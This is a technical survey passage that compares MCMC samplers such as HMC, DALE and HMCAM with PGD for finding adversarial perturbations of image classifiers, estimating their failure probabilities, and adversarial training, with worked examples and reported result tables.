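HMC uses the slope of the log density. Wang and colleagues explain it with a hockey puck that slides without friction over a surface of varying height. The puck's position is the perturbation, and the height of the surface is the potential energy U, defined as the negative logarithm of the target density, so the surface is low where the density is high. In Rice and colleagues' method, U is −t × log(loss) plus a constant when the base density is uniform. The puck also has a momentum p, with one component per pixel value, and a kinetic energy K, which is the sum of the squared components of p divided by 2σ². The total energy H = U + K stays constant if the motion is computed exactly.

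Each proposal begins with a fresh momentum from a normal distribution with variance σ². The algorithm then takes L leapfrog steps of size α, each of which consists of three updates:

p ← p + (α/2) · t · [gradient of log loss at δ]

δ ← δ + α · p / σ²

p ← p + (α/2) · t · [gradient of log loss at the new δ]

After the last step, the algorithm accepts the end point with probability min( 1, exp(H at the start − H at the end) ).

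Suppose t = 10 and the chain starts at a loss of 1.0 with a kinetic energy of 3. It moves to a point with loss 0.8, where the potential energy is higher by 10 × ln(1/0.8), or 2.23. Exact motion would conserve the total energy H, so the kinetic energy would fall to 0.77 and the chain would certainly accept the move. A random-walk chain would accept the same drop in loss only 11% of the time. Leapfrog motion is slightly inexact because its steps have a finite size. If the error leaves a kinetic energy of 0.87, H has risen by 0.1 and the acceptance probability is exp(−0.1), or 90%.

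The formula is valid because leapfrog steps are reversible and preserve volume. If the algorithm negated the final momentum and ran the same number of steps again, the puck would retrace its path to the start. The steps also neither compress nor spread out a cloud of pucks. Together, these properties make the two proposal terms in the Metropolis–Hastings formula cancel.

When a step would take the path outside the perturbation set, Rice and colleagues reflect it back inside. For example, if the limit is 0.03 per pixel and a step would move a pixel's perturbation from 0.028 to 0.033, the algorithm sets it to 2 × 0.03 − 0.033 = 0.027 and reverses the sign of that pixel's momentum. It repeats this until every pixel is within the limit.

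The target distribution of their chains also changes during the run, since t rises from 0 to q. For CIFAR-10 they used 50 values of t, with ten leapfrog steps at each. At q = 1,000, t rises by about 20 between draws, and the chain has only one proposal to adjust to each change.

### Langevin sampling in DALE

Langevin sampling amounts to HMC with one leapfrog step per proposal, and many implementations leave out the acceptance test. The update rule in the main text of Robey and colleagues is

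δ ← Π [ δ + η · sign( gradient of log loss + √(2ηT) · ξ ) ]

Here η is the step size, T the temperature, and Π the projection into the perturbation set. The noise ξ comes from a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a normal distribution. The sign function comes from using a kinetic energy proportional to the sum of the absolute momenta instead of the usual sum of squares, so a pixel's velocity depends only on the sign of its momentum. Every pixel therefore moves by exactly η before projection, and the noise can change only the direction.

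The derivation in the appendix also puts the noise inside the sign function, but the pseudocode has no sign function and moves each pixel by η times its gradient, plus the noise. With a step size η of 2/255 and the CIFAR-10 noise coefficient of 0.0001, the pseudocode moves a pixel whose log-loss gradient is 0.001 by 0.000008 because of the gradient and by about 0.0001 because of the noise. Twenty such steps would barely change the picture, so the signed rule probably produced the published results.

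Under the signed rule, the noise moves this pixel against its gradient once in 44,000 steps. For a pixel with a gradient of 0.0001, it does so in 18% of steps. The noise therefore matters mainly for pixels that have very little effect on the loss.

The rough estimate that DALE's long-run density is the loss raised to a power of about 1.6 million came from the textbook Langevin rule, which has no sign function. With the sign included, a pixel whose gradient g of the log loss is small compared with the noise coefficient s moves up with probability 1/2 + g/(2s) and down with probability 1/2 − g/(2s). In the long run, each position is more probable than the one below it by a factor of about 1 + 2g/s. A density proportional to the loss grows by a factor of about 1 + ηg over the same distance, where η is the step size. The two factors are equal if s = 2/η, which is 255 for steps of 2/255. With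 s = 0.0001, the long-run density is roughly the loss raised to a power between 1.3 and 2.6 million, a range that includes the rough estimate.

The loss inside the sampler also differs from the usual one. For CIFAR-10, Robey and colleagues used a KL divergence, as in TRADES, an established form of adversarial training. The divergence measures how far the network's output on the perturbed picture is from its output on the original, so a perturbation can score highly by changing the output a lot, even if the new answer is correct.

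### Projection and the density at the boundary

DALE and HMCAM project onto the perturbation set, as PGD does. Projection takes little compute, but it puts probability on the set's boundary, to which the target density assigns none.

The error from projection is easiest to calculate for a flat loss, where the correct density is uniform. Suppose each move adds Laplace noise with an average size of one tenth of the pixel's permitted range. With projection, the chain spends one sixth of its time with the pixel exactly at one of the two limits, which has probability zero under a uniform density. In a CIFAR-10 picture, about 512 of the 3,072 values would be at a limit at any moment. With reflection, the density stays uniform. Smaller moves reduce the error from projection. If the noise averages 1% of the range, projection puts about 2% of the probability on the limits.

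Projection also makes the sampler's moves irreversible. If a pixel's perturbation is 7/255 and the limit is 8/255, a move up by 2/255 ends at 8/255. The opposite move then takes it to 6/255, not back to 7/255. An acceptance test that assumes reversible moves therefore gives the wrong probabilities near the boundary, which is where most of the volume lies in a set with thousands of dimensions.

This distortion may do little harm in training. If the loss is nearly linear in the pixels over a small perturbation set, its highest values lie at the corners, where every pixel is at a limit. Projection moves the draws towards these corners, so an inaccurate sampler can still be a good attack, and its success as an attack is not evidence that it samples accurately.

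### HMCAM and its derivation

HMCAM starts from the unaltered picture and keeps two running averages for each pixel, one of the gradient g and one of its square:

v ← 0.95 · v + 0.05 · g

e ← 0.999 · e + 0.001 · g²

Both start at zero, so they are too small at first. The factors b₁ = 1 − 0.95^k and b₂ = 1 − 0.999^k, where k counts the steps, are meant to correct for this. With ê as the largest value of e so far and ε as the limit per pixel, the perturbation changes by

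δ ← Π [ δ + min( ε, α / (b₁ · √(ê/b₂)) ) · sign(v) ]

A small constant in the denominator prevents division by zero. The averages resemble those in Adam, a standard optimiser for network weights. Adam divides v by the root of the averaged squares, which is similar in size to v when the gradient is steady, so all weights move by similar amounts. HMCAM uses only the sign of v, so pixels with smaller gradients change more. Late in a run with α = 0.0001, a steady gradient of 0.05 gives a step of about 0.002, and a gradient of 0.02 gives about 0.005. A gradient of 0.01 would give about 0.01, but the main CIFAR-10 tests limit the step to 2/255, or about 0.008. The factor b₁ also multiplies the first step by 20, before any cap, even though taking the sign makes this correction unnecessary.

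Wang and colleagues argue that averaging makes the momentum depend less on the current position, since the newest gradient has a weight of only 5%, and that this makes the sequence an approximate Markov chain. The argument is weak because a Markov chain can depend on its current position to any degree, as long as it doesn't also depend on the earlier history. An average over past gradients adds that dependence on history unless the average is counted as part of the chain's state.

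After T steps the algorithm applies an acceptance test, resets the averages to zero and continues from the accepted point. Most of the attack tests used T = 50 and two such rounds, so the chain made two proposals.

Wang and colleagues start from Bayes' rule and take the target density within the perturbation set to be proportional to the probability that the network assigns to the right label. If the network gives the right label a probability of 0.9 on one perturbed picture and 0.1 on another, the first picture is nine times as probable under this density. The corresponding potential energy is the cross-entropy loss, which pushes the sampler's simulated particle towards low loss. A sampler that drew accurately from this density would therefore mostly collect pictures that the network labels correctly, whereas an attack needs pictures that it mislabels.

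The algorithm instead climbs the loss. It also reverses the standard acceptance test, accepting a move with probability min( 1, exp(H at the end − H at the start) ). The two reversals are consistent and suggest that the intended density was exp(loss), or one divided by the probability of the right label. This would make the second picture nine times as probable as the first. However, the reversed test also favours large momenta. A density that grows exponentially with momentum has no finite total over all momenta, so the test does not produce a valid joint density.

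Changing the sign in the derivation would still leave HMCAM without the randomness of HMC. HMC draws a new momentum for every proposal, whereas HMCAM sets it to zero. The inner loop contains no noise, so a given starting point always leads to the same end point. Because the momentum is zero at the start of a round, H is higher at the end whenever the loss has risen, and the test then always accepts. The random number in the test matters only if the ascent has lowered the loss. In ordinary use, HMCAM is therefore a deterministic optimiser with momentum that clears its averages halfway through.

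### PGD as a limiting case

Both groups present PGD as a special case of their sampler. Comparing the parts shows how much of each sampler must be removed to get PGD.

| Procedure | Random element | Accept-or-reject test | Treatment of the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random-walk Metropolis–Hastings | Every proposed move | Standard | Rejects moves outside the set |
| HMC of Rice and colleagues | Fresh momentum for each proposal | Standard | Reflection |
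| DALE | Noise at each step | None | Projection |
| HMCAM | The test only | Reversed | Projection |
| PGD | Starting point only | None | Projection |

DALE needs the smallest change to become PGD. As T falls to zero, the noise disappears. The gradient of the log loss is the gradient of the loss divided by the loss. Since the loss is positive, the two gradients have the same sign in every pixel, so the signed rule becomes exactly the PGD update if the loss is cross-entropy. The version in the pseudocode instead becomes gradient ascent on the log loss, in which pixels with larger gradients move further.

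Wang and colleagues get from HMC to PGD by setting the momentum equal to the current gradient, which removes the random momentum and the memory of earlier steps. PGD also requires dropping the acceptance test and climbing their potential energy instead of descending it. They describe PGD with several random starts as a parallel form of HMC with independent runs. After these changes, both methods still move a position along the sign of a gradient.

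The claim is therefore correct about a single update, but we can infer little from it about the resulting distribution. A Langevin chain that runs to convergence at a very low temperature concentrates near the global maximum of the loss, while PGD, at a temperature of exactly zero, stops at whatever local maximum it reaches. These behaviors are consistent because the time to convergence grows without limit as the temperature falls toward zero. A programmer can still use the relationship to turn PGD code into an approximate Langevin sampler by adding a noise term and varying its size.

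As evidence that DALE and PGD behave differently, Robey and colleagues plotted the perturbations from the last stage of MNIST training along the two directions in which the images vary most. DALE's perturbations varied less than PGD's along the second direction, which they interpret as a sign of stronger attacks. The comparison does not isolate the effect of sampling, because each method attacked the network it was used to train and DALE searched with a different loss.

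### Burn-in, correlated draws and mixing

Burn-in, the usual remedy for the influence of the starting point, means running the chain for a while and discarding the early draws. In their tests with rotations and crops, Rice and colleagues ran 20 steps at each of 500 values of t and kept only the last.

Burn-in does not remove the correlation between later draws. If successive draws have a correlation of 0.9, and the correlation decays geometrically with the number of steps between draws, 100 draws estimate an average about as well as five independent ones. So training on ten successive perturbations from one chain may help the network little more than training on one.

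A chain mixes well if it visits all the important regions in the right proportions within a reasonable time. This is hardest when the regions are separate. Suppose an image has two equally large high-loss regions, one with a loss of 1 and the other with a loss of 2, and that gradient ascent reaches the first from 90% of starting points. Under a density proportional to exp(5 × loss), the second region is exp(5), or about 148, times as probable as the first. PGD with random starts would still end in the first region 90% of the time. So would gradient-following chains too short to cross between the regions, however carefully their designer chose the density. The gap between these results and the target density would be smaller for the images that Mądry and colleagues examined, where the maxima had similar heights.

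Momentum helps the chain cross shallow dips between regions but not deep ones. Under the density loss^1000, a 1% dip in the loss raises the potential energy by 10. If the momentum in one direction has to supply this energy, fewer than one in 100,000 freshly drawn momenta are large enough. In the method of Rice and colleagues, t rises, so the chain can cross early, while the density is still flat. After that, it is largely confined to the region it has reached.

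Their results allow a partial check on mixing at q = 1, where the density stays fairly flat and plain random sampling is reliable. For pixel changes on a CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training, the chain and random sampling agree to three decimal places. For rotations and crops, the chain gives 0.444 and random sampling gives 0.450. At large q, where the chain is supposed to be useful, random sampling is no longer a reliable check.

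The test with rotations and crops provides another check on how well the chains mixed. At q = 1,000, a region containing only one millionth of all transformations brings the true measure to within 1.4% of the lowest loss in that region. For the ordinary network, the estimate was 4.889, but the highest loss the chains found averaged 5.625. With only five settings to vary, a region of nearly maximal loss is unlikely to be much smaller than one millionth. The estimate is therefore probably about 10% too low, which suggests that the chains lagged behind the changing density or stayed in regions of lower loss. If so, they mixed imperfectly even in this small space and with about 10,000 moves per image.

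Chains for pixels are much shorter. In DALE's usual CIFAR-10 setting, each weight update follows ten sampling steps. If η is 2/255, a steady gradient can move a pixel across its full range, from −8/255 to 8/255, in eight steps. Without a gradient, a random walk typically covers a distance of only about three steps in ten moves and needs about 64 moves to cover eight. Ten steps are therefore enough to increase the loss but too few to make the sample independent of its starting point. Robey and colleagues write that a DALE iteration "effectively amounts to a step of projected gradient ascent with noise". They also found that lengthening training chains from four steps to 20 raised robust accuracy by less than one percentage point. Such a small gain would be surprising if the benefit came from convergence to the target density.

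Rice and colleagues make a similar argument for using HMC in training. On MNIST, they used 25 draws with two leapfrog steps each, and expected even so few steps to work better than random noise because HMC follows the gradient. Following the gradient is a sound reason to expect high-loss inputs, but the same reason would apply equally to an optimiser.

Warm starts make short chains easier to justify. Because the network changes only slightly at each weight update, a chain can continue from its last position instead of starting again. Wang and colleagues borrow this idea from contrastive divergence, a method for training generative models with very short chains. Their algorithm, Contrastive Adversarial Training, alternates a few input updates with one weight update and repeats this several times on the same images. But its input updates have no noise or acceptance test, so they don't sample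 from a density, although the warm start still saves steps.

For high-dimensional pixel changes, chains of a few to a hundred steps are better described as noisy gradient ascent than as samplers of the stated density. These experiments don't rule out that longer runs with a valid acceptance test could do better. A convincing test would be to start chains from widely separated perturbations and check whether they eventually visit the same regions equally often.

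### Learned samplers

A learned sampler avoids running a chain for every draw. In one version, a generator network takes random numbers, and often the image too, and outputs a perturbation in one pass. A final layer can squash each output value to between −ε and ε, so the result is always in the perturbation set. Training adjusts the generator's weights to raise the classifier's average loss on the perturbed images. Robey and colleagues note that a generator usually takes far fewer random numbers than the image has pixels, so its perturbations lie on a surface of much lower dimension. The generator also has to keep learning during adversarial training, because the classifier changes with every weight update.

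If the generator is trained only to raise the average loss, its optimum is to produce the highest-loss perturbation every time, so nothing keeps its outputs varied. Adding a term that rewards entropy counteracts this collapse, and if the generator is flexible enough, the optimum is again a density proportional to exp(c × loss).

A simpler learned sampler fits a parametric distribution, such as a Gaussian, to the damaging perturbations around one image, and can do this without gradients from the classifier. The algorithm draws perturbations, measures their losses, and shifts the mean towards the draws with the highest losses. NAttack, a 2019 attack that Wang and colleagues use for comparison, works roughly this way. A single Gaussian has one peak, so it can cover one high-loss region but not several separate ones.

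## Attack tests: what sampling finds on networks already trained

Training on sampled counter-examples can do better than training with PGD only if the sampler finds something that PGD misses. Researchers can check this by running both attacks on a network that is already trained. Such a test can show that the sampler fools the network on more images than PGD does, that its counter-examples also fool other networks, or that it finds very rare failures. It cannot show that training on these counter-examples helps, because training changes the network. Training the network to resist a counter-example that PGD finds may also remove a nearby one that PGD misses.

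The usual score, the success rate, also doesn't measure how varied an attack's counter-examples are. It counts an image as broken after one counter-example, so an attack that returns a thousand different ones for an image scores no higher than an attack that returns one.

The attack comparisons date from 2018 to 2020, and their main baseline is PGD, with or without momentum. None includes AutoAttack, which has since become a common test of robust accuracy. AutoAttack is a fixed set of strong attacks, one of them gradient-free.

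### HMCAM on CIFAR-10

Wang and colleagues compared HMCAM with momentum PGD, which follows an accumulation of past gradients instead of only the latest one. Both attacks could change each pixel by at most 2/255 and took 100 steps, which HMCAM split into two rounds of 50. Each attack built its examples on one of four ordinarily trained networks. Wang and colleagues then measured how often the examples fooled that network (a direct attack) and how often they fooled the other three and an adversarially trained ResNet32 (transfer).

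They also ran HMCAM in one round of 100 steps, without the restart halfway. The table gives success rates in percent, and the transfer rates are averages over the four other networks.

| Network used to build the examples | Direct: momentum PGD | Direct: HMCAM | Transfer: momentum PGD | Transfer: HMCAM without restart | Transfer: HMCAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet32 | 98.93 | 98.76 | 40.5 | 43.5 | 44.2 |
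| VGG16 | 83.64 | 93.29 | 46.8 | 46.9 | 49.2 |
| ResNeXt | 98.02 | 97.75 | 49.5 | 51.9 | 52.5 |
| DenseNet121 | 97.83 | 96.39 | 43.3 | 46.0 | 46.6 |

In direct attacks on three of the networks, momentum PGD is slightly ahead. It already succeeds on about 98% of the pictures, so a better search could add little.

VGG16 is the only one of the four networks where momentum PGD clearly misses failures. HMCAM gains almost ten points over momentum PGD there. Without the restart it reaches 86.76%, so about two thirds of the gain comes from the restart. But HMCAM is close to a deterministic optimiser, so the restart mainly resets its running averages. A fair test of sampling would have given momentum PGD a restart as well.

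Transfer improves in all sixteen combinations of networks, by between 0.4 and 4.8 points. For examples built on ResNet32, ResNeXt or DenseNet121, the average gain is 3.4 points, and it is still 2.8 points without the restart. Most of the improvement on these networks thus comes from the way HMCAM averages gradients and sets its step sizes. The exception is examples built on VGG16, where the restart accounts for nearly all of the improvement.

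The largest transfer gain came from examples built on several networks at once. Against the adversarially trained ResNet32, which was not among those networks, momentum PGD succeeded on 21.23% of pictures, HMCAM without the restart on 28.31% and full HMCAM on 30.11%. Better transfer helps an attacker who cannot see inside the target, but it matters less for adversarial training, where the attack has full access to the network.

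To show variety, Wang and colleagues plot 500 adversarial versions of one picture. They read the plot as showing that HMCAM explores the region of counter-examples more fully than PGD with 500 random starts. But the plot is poor evidence of how much of the region the draws cover, because it uses t-SNE, which flattens many dimensions into two and mainly preserves which points are close neighbours.

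### HMCAM on ImageNet and on face recognition services

A harder test used adversarially trained networks for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The attacks were targeted, so they had to produce one chosen wrong label, and they could change each pixel by up to 16/255. Against a ResNet152, HMCAM succeeded on 17.29% of pictures after ten steps and PGD on 5.48%. After 100 steps, the figures were 35.07% and 31.04%. Across this network and two others with added denoising layers, HMCAM led by 10 to 13 percentage points after ten steps and by 4 to 5 after 100.

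HMCAM's lead over PGD shrinks in longer runs, as it would if HMCAM were a faster optimiser. If HMCAM's extra successes came from regions that gradient ascent cannot reach, longer runs should not have helped PGD catch up so much. HMCAM also takes very large first steps, which is a big advantage in a run of ten steps. The remaining lead at 100 steps may reflect a real difference in what the attacks find, or it may shrink further in longer runs.

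Wang and colleagues also attacked three commercial services that recognise celebrities. They built perturbations for ten pairs of faces on their own network and counted a success only if all five images in a sequence fooled the service. HMCAM succeeded on eight pairs against Clarifai, two against Amazon's service and one against Microsoft's. A method from a 2018 attack competition succeeded on three pairs against Clarifai and none against the other two. These results are evidence that the perturbations transfer to other networks, though ten pairs is a small sample. They aren't evidence that the images are varied, because five nearly identical images could pass the test.

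### Moving a batch of pictures together

Zheng, Chen and Ren (2018), in *Distributionally Adversarial Attack*, search for a distribution over the pictures in a data set, whereas a sampler such as DALE uses a distribution over the perturbations of a single picture. Their attack, DAA, jointly perturbs a batch of 100 to 200 test pictures to raise their losses and move the batch away from the original data. Each picture ends up with one perturbation, as in PGD.

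In the main version, picture i moves at each step in the direction

sign( gᵢ + (c/M) × sum over j of [ Kᵢⱼ · gⱼ + push of picture j on picture i ] )

Here g is the gradient of a picture's loss, M is the batch size, and c is a constant. K is a weight that shrinks as the distance between two pictures grows, and the push drives neighbours apart. The attack uses no Markov chain, and its only noise is an optional random start. With c = 0, or with one picture in the batch, the attack is PGD.

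The other pictures have little influence. Zheng and colleagues scale K so that two pictures at the median distance have a weight of 1/M. With their MNIST settings, c = 1.1 and M = 200, the gradient of another picture at that distance counts about 0.00003 times as much as a picture's own gradient. The added terms therefore determine the direction mainly for pixels whose own gradient is close to zero.

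Zheng and colleagues tested DAA on networks trained with PGD. The table shows the networks' accuracy under attack, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

| Data set and limit per pixel | Runs per picture | After PGD | After DAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 50 random starts | 89.49% | 88.79% |
| Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), 0.2 | 1 | 71.5% | 67.6% |
| Fashion-MNIST, 0.2 | 10 random starts | 68.54% | 65.70% |
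| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 1 | 45.09% | 44.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 16/255 | 1 | 14.59% | 14.43% |

DAA's gains on the two simple data sets are real, and it led the public rankings for attacks on Mądry's networks at the time. The paper shows ten MNIST digits on which DAA succeeded and PGD failed from all 50 starts, which is direct evidence that PGD can miss counter-examples. But on Fashion-MNIST, restarts cut DAA's lead from 3.9 points to 2.8.

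On CIFAR-10, DAA's lead over PGD at 8/255 is 0.11 points, or 11 images in 10,000, and with a different loss function PGD leads by 0.03 points. Zheng and colleagues suspect that a batch of test images represents this data set too poorly. They compare their ImageNet result, a drop in accuracy to 16.43%, with a random-start version of the one-step attack, not with PGD. In Wang and colleagues' own ImageNet test, DAA did worse than PGD on all three networks, with 27.31% against 31.04% on the ResNet152 after 100 steps.

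### Pairs of inputs far from the data

The attacks so far all start from a labelled picture and stay near it. In *Global Adversarial Attacks for Assessing Deep Learning Robustness*, Hu, Shah and colleagues (2019) instead searched the whole input space for two almost identical inputs that the network labels differently, which requires no correct label. The two inputs could differ by at most 0.1 per pixel on MNIST and 0.005, or about 1.3/255, on CIFAR-10. Because most of the input space is noise, Hu and colleagues trained their networks with an extra class, "meaningless", for random images.

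The gradient method, global PGD, holds one input of a pair fixed and moves the other for 30 steps to make their labels differ. It then swaps the roles, and repeats this for 100 rounds. The MCMC method starts with rounds of global PGD (30 of the 100 on CIFAR-10). In each later round, it proposes 59 pairs near the current one, favouring the direction of the gradient, and applies an acceptance test to the pair with the highest loss. The target density comes from extreme value theory, which describes the distribution of the largest of many random draws. The algorithm fits this density to the highest losses found so far.

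The result is closer to a randomised search than to a sampler with a stated density. The target changes every round, and the acceptance formula uses the probability of proposing a single pair, although the proposal is the best of 59.

On a CIFAR-10 network trained with PGD, ordinary PGD attacks around test pictures succeeded 21.19% of the time. Starting from test pictures, global PGD produced pairs with different labels 98.26% of the time, and the MCMC method did so 98.25% of the time. Equal success rates were almost guaranteed because nearly a third of the MCMC method's pairs came from its rounds of global PGD, and the method counts the previous pair again when its acceptance test rejects a proposal. The 10,000 pairs also come from only 100 starting points.

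The MCMC method's pairs had an average loss of 5.47, against 4.77 for global PGD, and its final pair had the higher loss from 74 of the 100 starting pictures. The two methods need a similar amount of computation per round, so this result favours random search. The result reversed on a CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training. There, global PGD's average loss was 11.30, against 8.94 for the MCMC method, and the MCMC method had the higher loss from only 12 of 100 starting pictures.

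Hu and colleagues conclude that PGD training offers little or no defence against such pairs. The success rates only weakly support this conclusion, because every network that uses more than one label has such pairs. If a picture that the network labels "cat" changes gradually into one that it labels "ship", the label has to switch somewhere, and two inputs on either side of the switch form a pair. Even a network that behaved perfectly around every real photograph would fail this test.

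The loss is more informative, since it measures how abruptly the output changes. On CIFAR-10, PGD training cut the average loss found by global PGD from 11.30 to 4.77 for searches that began at test images. On MNIST it fell only from 10.18 to 8.61, and for searches that began at noise images it rose from 6.58 to 12.07. PGD training seems to smooth the network's output in some regions but make it change more abruptly in others that the training data don't cover. Whether this matters depends on how many of the pairs a person would recognise. Some look like digits, but the success rate gives every pair equal weight. Most of the pairs have no correct label, so adversarial training could use them only after someone labelled them, or with a loss that rewards giving both inputs the same answer.

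### Estimating the probability of failure by splitting

Sampling has a clearer advantage for measuring how often a network fails. PGD can show that a counter-example exists, but it doesn't estimate what share of the perturbation set is made up of counter-examples. Webb and colleagues estimate this share with adaptive multi-level splitting, which breaks one very rare event into a series of fairly likely ones.

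For a classifier, the method scores each perturbed picture by the network's highest output for a wrong class minus its output for the right one. A score of zero or more means a counter-example. The method then works in levels:

1. Draw 10,000 perturbations at random and find the score that the top tenth of them reach.
2. Keep these 1,000 and copy them at random until there are 10,000 again.
3. Move each copy by many random-walk Metropolis–Hastings steps, rejecting any move that takes the score below the level.
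4. Repeat with the new population until the level reaches zero.

Each level multiplies the estimate by 0.1. If the population passes six levels and 30% of the final population are counter-examples, the estimated probability of failure is 0.1⁶ × 0.3, or 3 in ten million. Plain random sampling would need more than three million draws, on average, to find one counter-example. Because a network may have no counter-examples, the method stops and returns zero when the running estimate falls below a chosen threshold.

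Webb and colleagues tested splitting on a small network with six inputs that predicts whether two cars will collide. Formal verification had already settled 500 properties of this network and shown that 172 could be violated. Splitting found a counter-example for each of the 172, in about three seconds per property. Plain random sampling took about three minutes per property and missed eight of the rarest counter-examples, despite ten billion draws for each property.

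On image networks, splitting and plain sampling gave consistent estimates wherever failures were common enough for plain sampling to measure. For a CIFAR-100 network with about two million weights, plain sampling took about an hour and splitting took 5 to 15 minutes. Splitting needed more moves per level on CIFAR-10 images than on MNIST digits, up to 2,000, because CIFAR-10 images have about four times as many pixel values.

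The estimator can also track a network during training. Webb and colleagues applied it to an MNIST network being trained with a provable defence against changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. The probability of failure fell for changes of up to 0.2, but for changes of up to 0.3 it began to rise again after about 20 passes through the data. Measuring robust accuracy at 0.1 would not have shown this rise.

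These tests compare splitting with random sampling and formal methods, but not with PGD, and Webb and colleagues warn that splitting may miss counter-examples that a deliberate attacker would find. The warning is serious for images. In the training experiment, the method treated any probability below exp(−250), or about 10⁻¹⁰⁹, as zero. A box that spans 70% of the permitted range of each of an MNIST digit's 784 pixels fills only about 10⁻¹²¹ of the perturbation set, so the network could fail everywhere in the box and still get a failure probability of zero.

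### Estimating high losses by path sampling

Rice and colleagues' q-norm measures how high the loss gets rather than how often the network fails. Path sampling estimates it by running a chain with density proportional to loss^t, raising t from 0 to q, and taking the geometric mean of the losses along the chain.

An example shows why this can work when random sampling fails. Suppose one perturbation in 10,000 has a loss of 10 and all others have a loss of 1. At q = 100, the true q-norm is (10⁻⁴ × 10¹⁰⁰)^(1/100), or about 9.1. A tester who draws 100 random perturbations has a 99% chance of missing the rare ones and estimating the norm as 1. Under the density loss^t, the rare perturbations have more than half of the probability once 10^t exceeds 10,000, or t exceeds 4. About 96% of the chain's draws should therefore have a loss of 10 and the other 4% a loss of 1. Their geometric mean is 10^0.96,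 or about 9.1, which matches the true norm.

The calculation assumes that the chain finds the rare region when t passes 4. If it doesn't, the estimate stays at 1, just as with random sampling. Such errors make a network look safer than it is.

Rice and colleagues report much better estimates than random sampling gives. They compared networks with ordinary training, data augmentation and adversarial training, and found a trade-off between levels of robustness that would not show up in the average or worst case alone.

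### Later estimators that use gradients

The method of Webb and colleagues needs only the network's outputs. Tit, Furon and Rousset (2021), in *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness*, kept the splitting approach but, instead of measuring the probability of failure, used a hypothesis test to check whether it lies below a critical level. They report that the test needs few runs of the network.

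Two years later the same researchers added gradients. They cite evidence that for an input with d values, an adversarial change needs only about 1/√d of the strength of random noise to cause an error. For a CIFAR-10 picture this is about 1/55, so a chain that follows the gradient should reach failures much sooner than a random walk. Tit, Furon and Rousset (2023), in *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation*, replace the hard levels of splitting with a smooth density

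base density × exp( −β × shortfall )

The shortfall is the amount by which the score falls below zero, and it is zero for every counter-example. As β rises from 0, the density moves from plain noise towards noise that causes a failure. The density is smooth enough for HMC or Langevin steps, and both versions keep the Metropolis–Hastings test.

Tit and colleagues compared the estimators on a linear model whose true probability of failure they could calculate, counting each gradient as two runs of the model. At a probability of one in a million, gradients helped only when few runs were allowed. At one in a trillion, the gradient-based estimators were clearly more accurate than both splitting and a random-walk version of the same algorithm, even with larger budgets. HMC did no better than the simpler Langevin steps. But a linear model is the easiest case for gradients, because it has one failure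 region and the gradient points straight at it from everywhere. A deep network may have many separate failure regions, and the chain would have to visit all of them to get the probability right.

In *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) apply splitting to a whole region of inputs instead of the neighbourhood of one picture. They describe the region with a probabilistic program, which generates inputs at random, so that the measurement covers only meaningful inputs. This avoids the main weakness of the attack by Hu and colleagues, which counts failures on noise. Li and colleagues report that their method can also find rare and varied counter-examples for adversarial training.

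## Training experiments scored against worst-case attacks

On CIFAR-10, both of the main sampling-based training methods have higher reported robust accuracy than PGD training. With changes of up to 8/255 per pixel and a test attack of 20 PGD steps, Wang and colleagues' method leads by 7.8 and 4.9 percentage points on two networks, and DALE leads by up to 3.6 points. These are large differences for this field. But each method also changes other things, including the loss and the training schedule, so the way it finds perturbations may not explain the whole lead.

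### Contrastive Adversarial Training

In Contrastive Adversarial Training (CAT), Wang and colleagues save attack steps by continuing each search from one weight update to the next. For each batch of images, the method works as follows:

1. Add uniform random noise, within the limit, to every image.
2. Move the images K steps in a direction meant to raise the loss.
3. Take one step on the weights, using the moved images as training data.
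4. Go back to the second step, starting from where the images are now, until the weights have had T updates.

In the ImageNet experiments, K times T was 4, so each batch received four image updates. CAT does not sample from a target density, because its only random element is the noise in the first step and it has no acceptance test.

The printed algorithm also omits a step, because after each image update it clips the momentum to the permitted range but not the perturbation. Each update moves every pixel by the full limit, so an implementation that followed the algorithm literally would train on changes larger than 8/255, which would tend to raise robust accuracy and lower clean accuracy. The working code presumably clips the perturbation too, since this is standard practice.

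The word "contrastive" refers to the loss that CAT climbs in the second step. An ordinary attack climbs the cross-entropy. The gradient of the cross-entropy with respect to the network's final scores is p − y, where p is the list of predicted probabilities and y is a list with 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. CAT adds the change in the predictions since the previous round:

(p_new − y) + (p_new − p_old)

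Suppose a network gave a perturbed picture of a cat the probabilities 0.7 for cat, 0.2 for dog and 0.1 for ship in the previous round, and now gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The cross-entropy gradient is −0.4 for cat, +0.3 for dog and +0.1 for ship. The extra term changes these values to −0.5, +0.4 and +0.1. It works much like momentum. Because the probability of "dog" has risen, the attack now pushes four times as hard towards "dog" as towards "ship", rather than three times as hard.

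The extra term can also move the picture in the wrong direction. The old predictions come from the network before its last weight update, which was meant to raise the probability of the right answer. If the right answer is "cat" and its probability has risen from 0.5 to 0.8, the cross-entropy gradient for "cat" is −0.2 and the extra term is +0.3. The sum is positive, so the next step moves the picture back towards "cat". Wang and colleagues defend the term, arguing that the newer network is closer to the truth and therefore corrects the search. They do not report CAT's accuracy without the term.

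The experiments compared CAT with PGD training, which used ten steps per weight update, and with two faster methods. Free adversarial training uses each gradient computation to update both the images and the weights. YOPO runs most of its attack steps through the network's first layer only. The table gives percentage accuracy on CIFAR-10, averaged over five runs. Carlini–Wagner (CW) is a gradient attack that targets the gap between the correct class's score and the highest score among the wrong classes.

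| Network | Training | Clean | PGD | Momentum PGD | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preact-ResNet18 | PGD | 84.96 | 41.58 | 39.47 | 58.88 |
| Preact-ResNet18 | Free | 82.44 | 42.07 | 41.88 | 57.02 |
| Preact-ResNet18 | YOPO | 82.65 | 42.56 | 41.85 | 56.93 |
| Preact-ResNet18 | CAT | 81.54 | 49.37 | 48.56 | 61.28 |
| Wide ResNet34 | PGD | 87.11 | 48.4 | 44.37 | 45.91 |
| Wide ResNet34 | Free | 84.29 | 47.8 | 47.01 | 46.71 |
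| Wide ResNet34 | YOPO | 84.72 | 46.4 | 47.24 | 47.5 |
| Wide ResNet34 | CAT | 85.39 | 53.3 | 52.41 | 52.55 |

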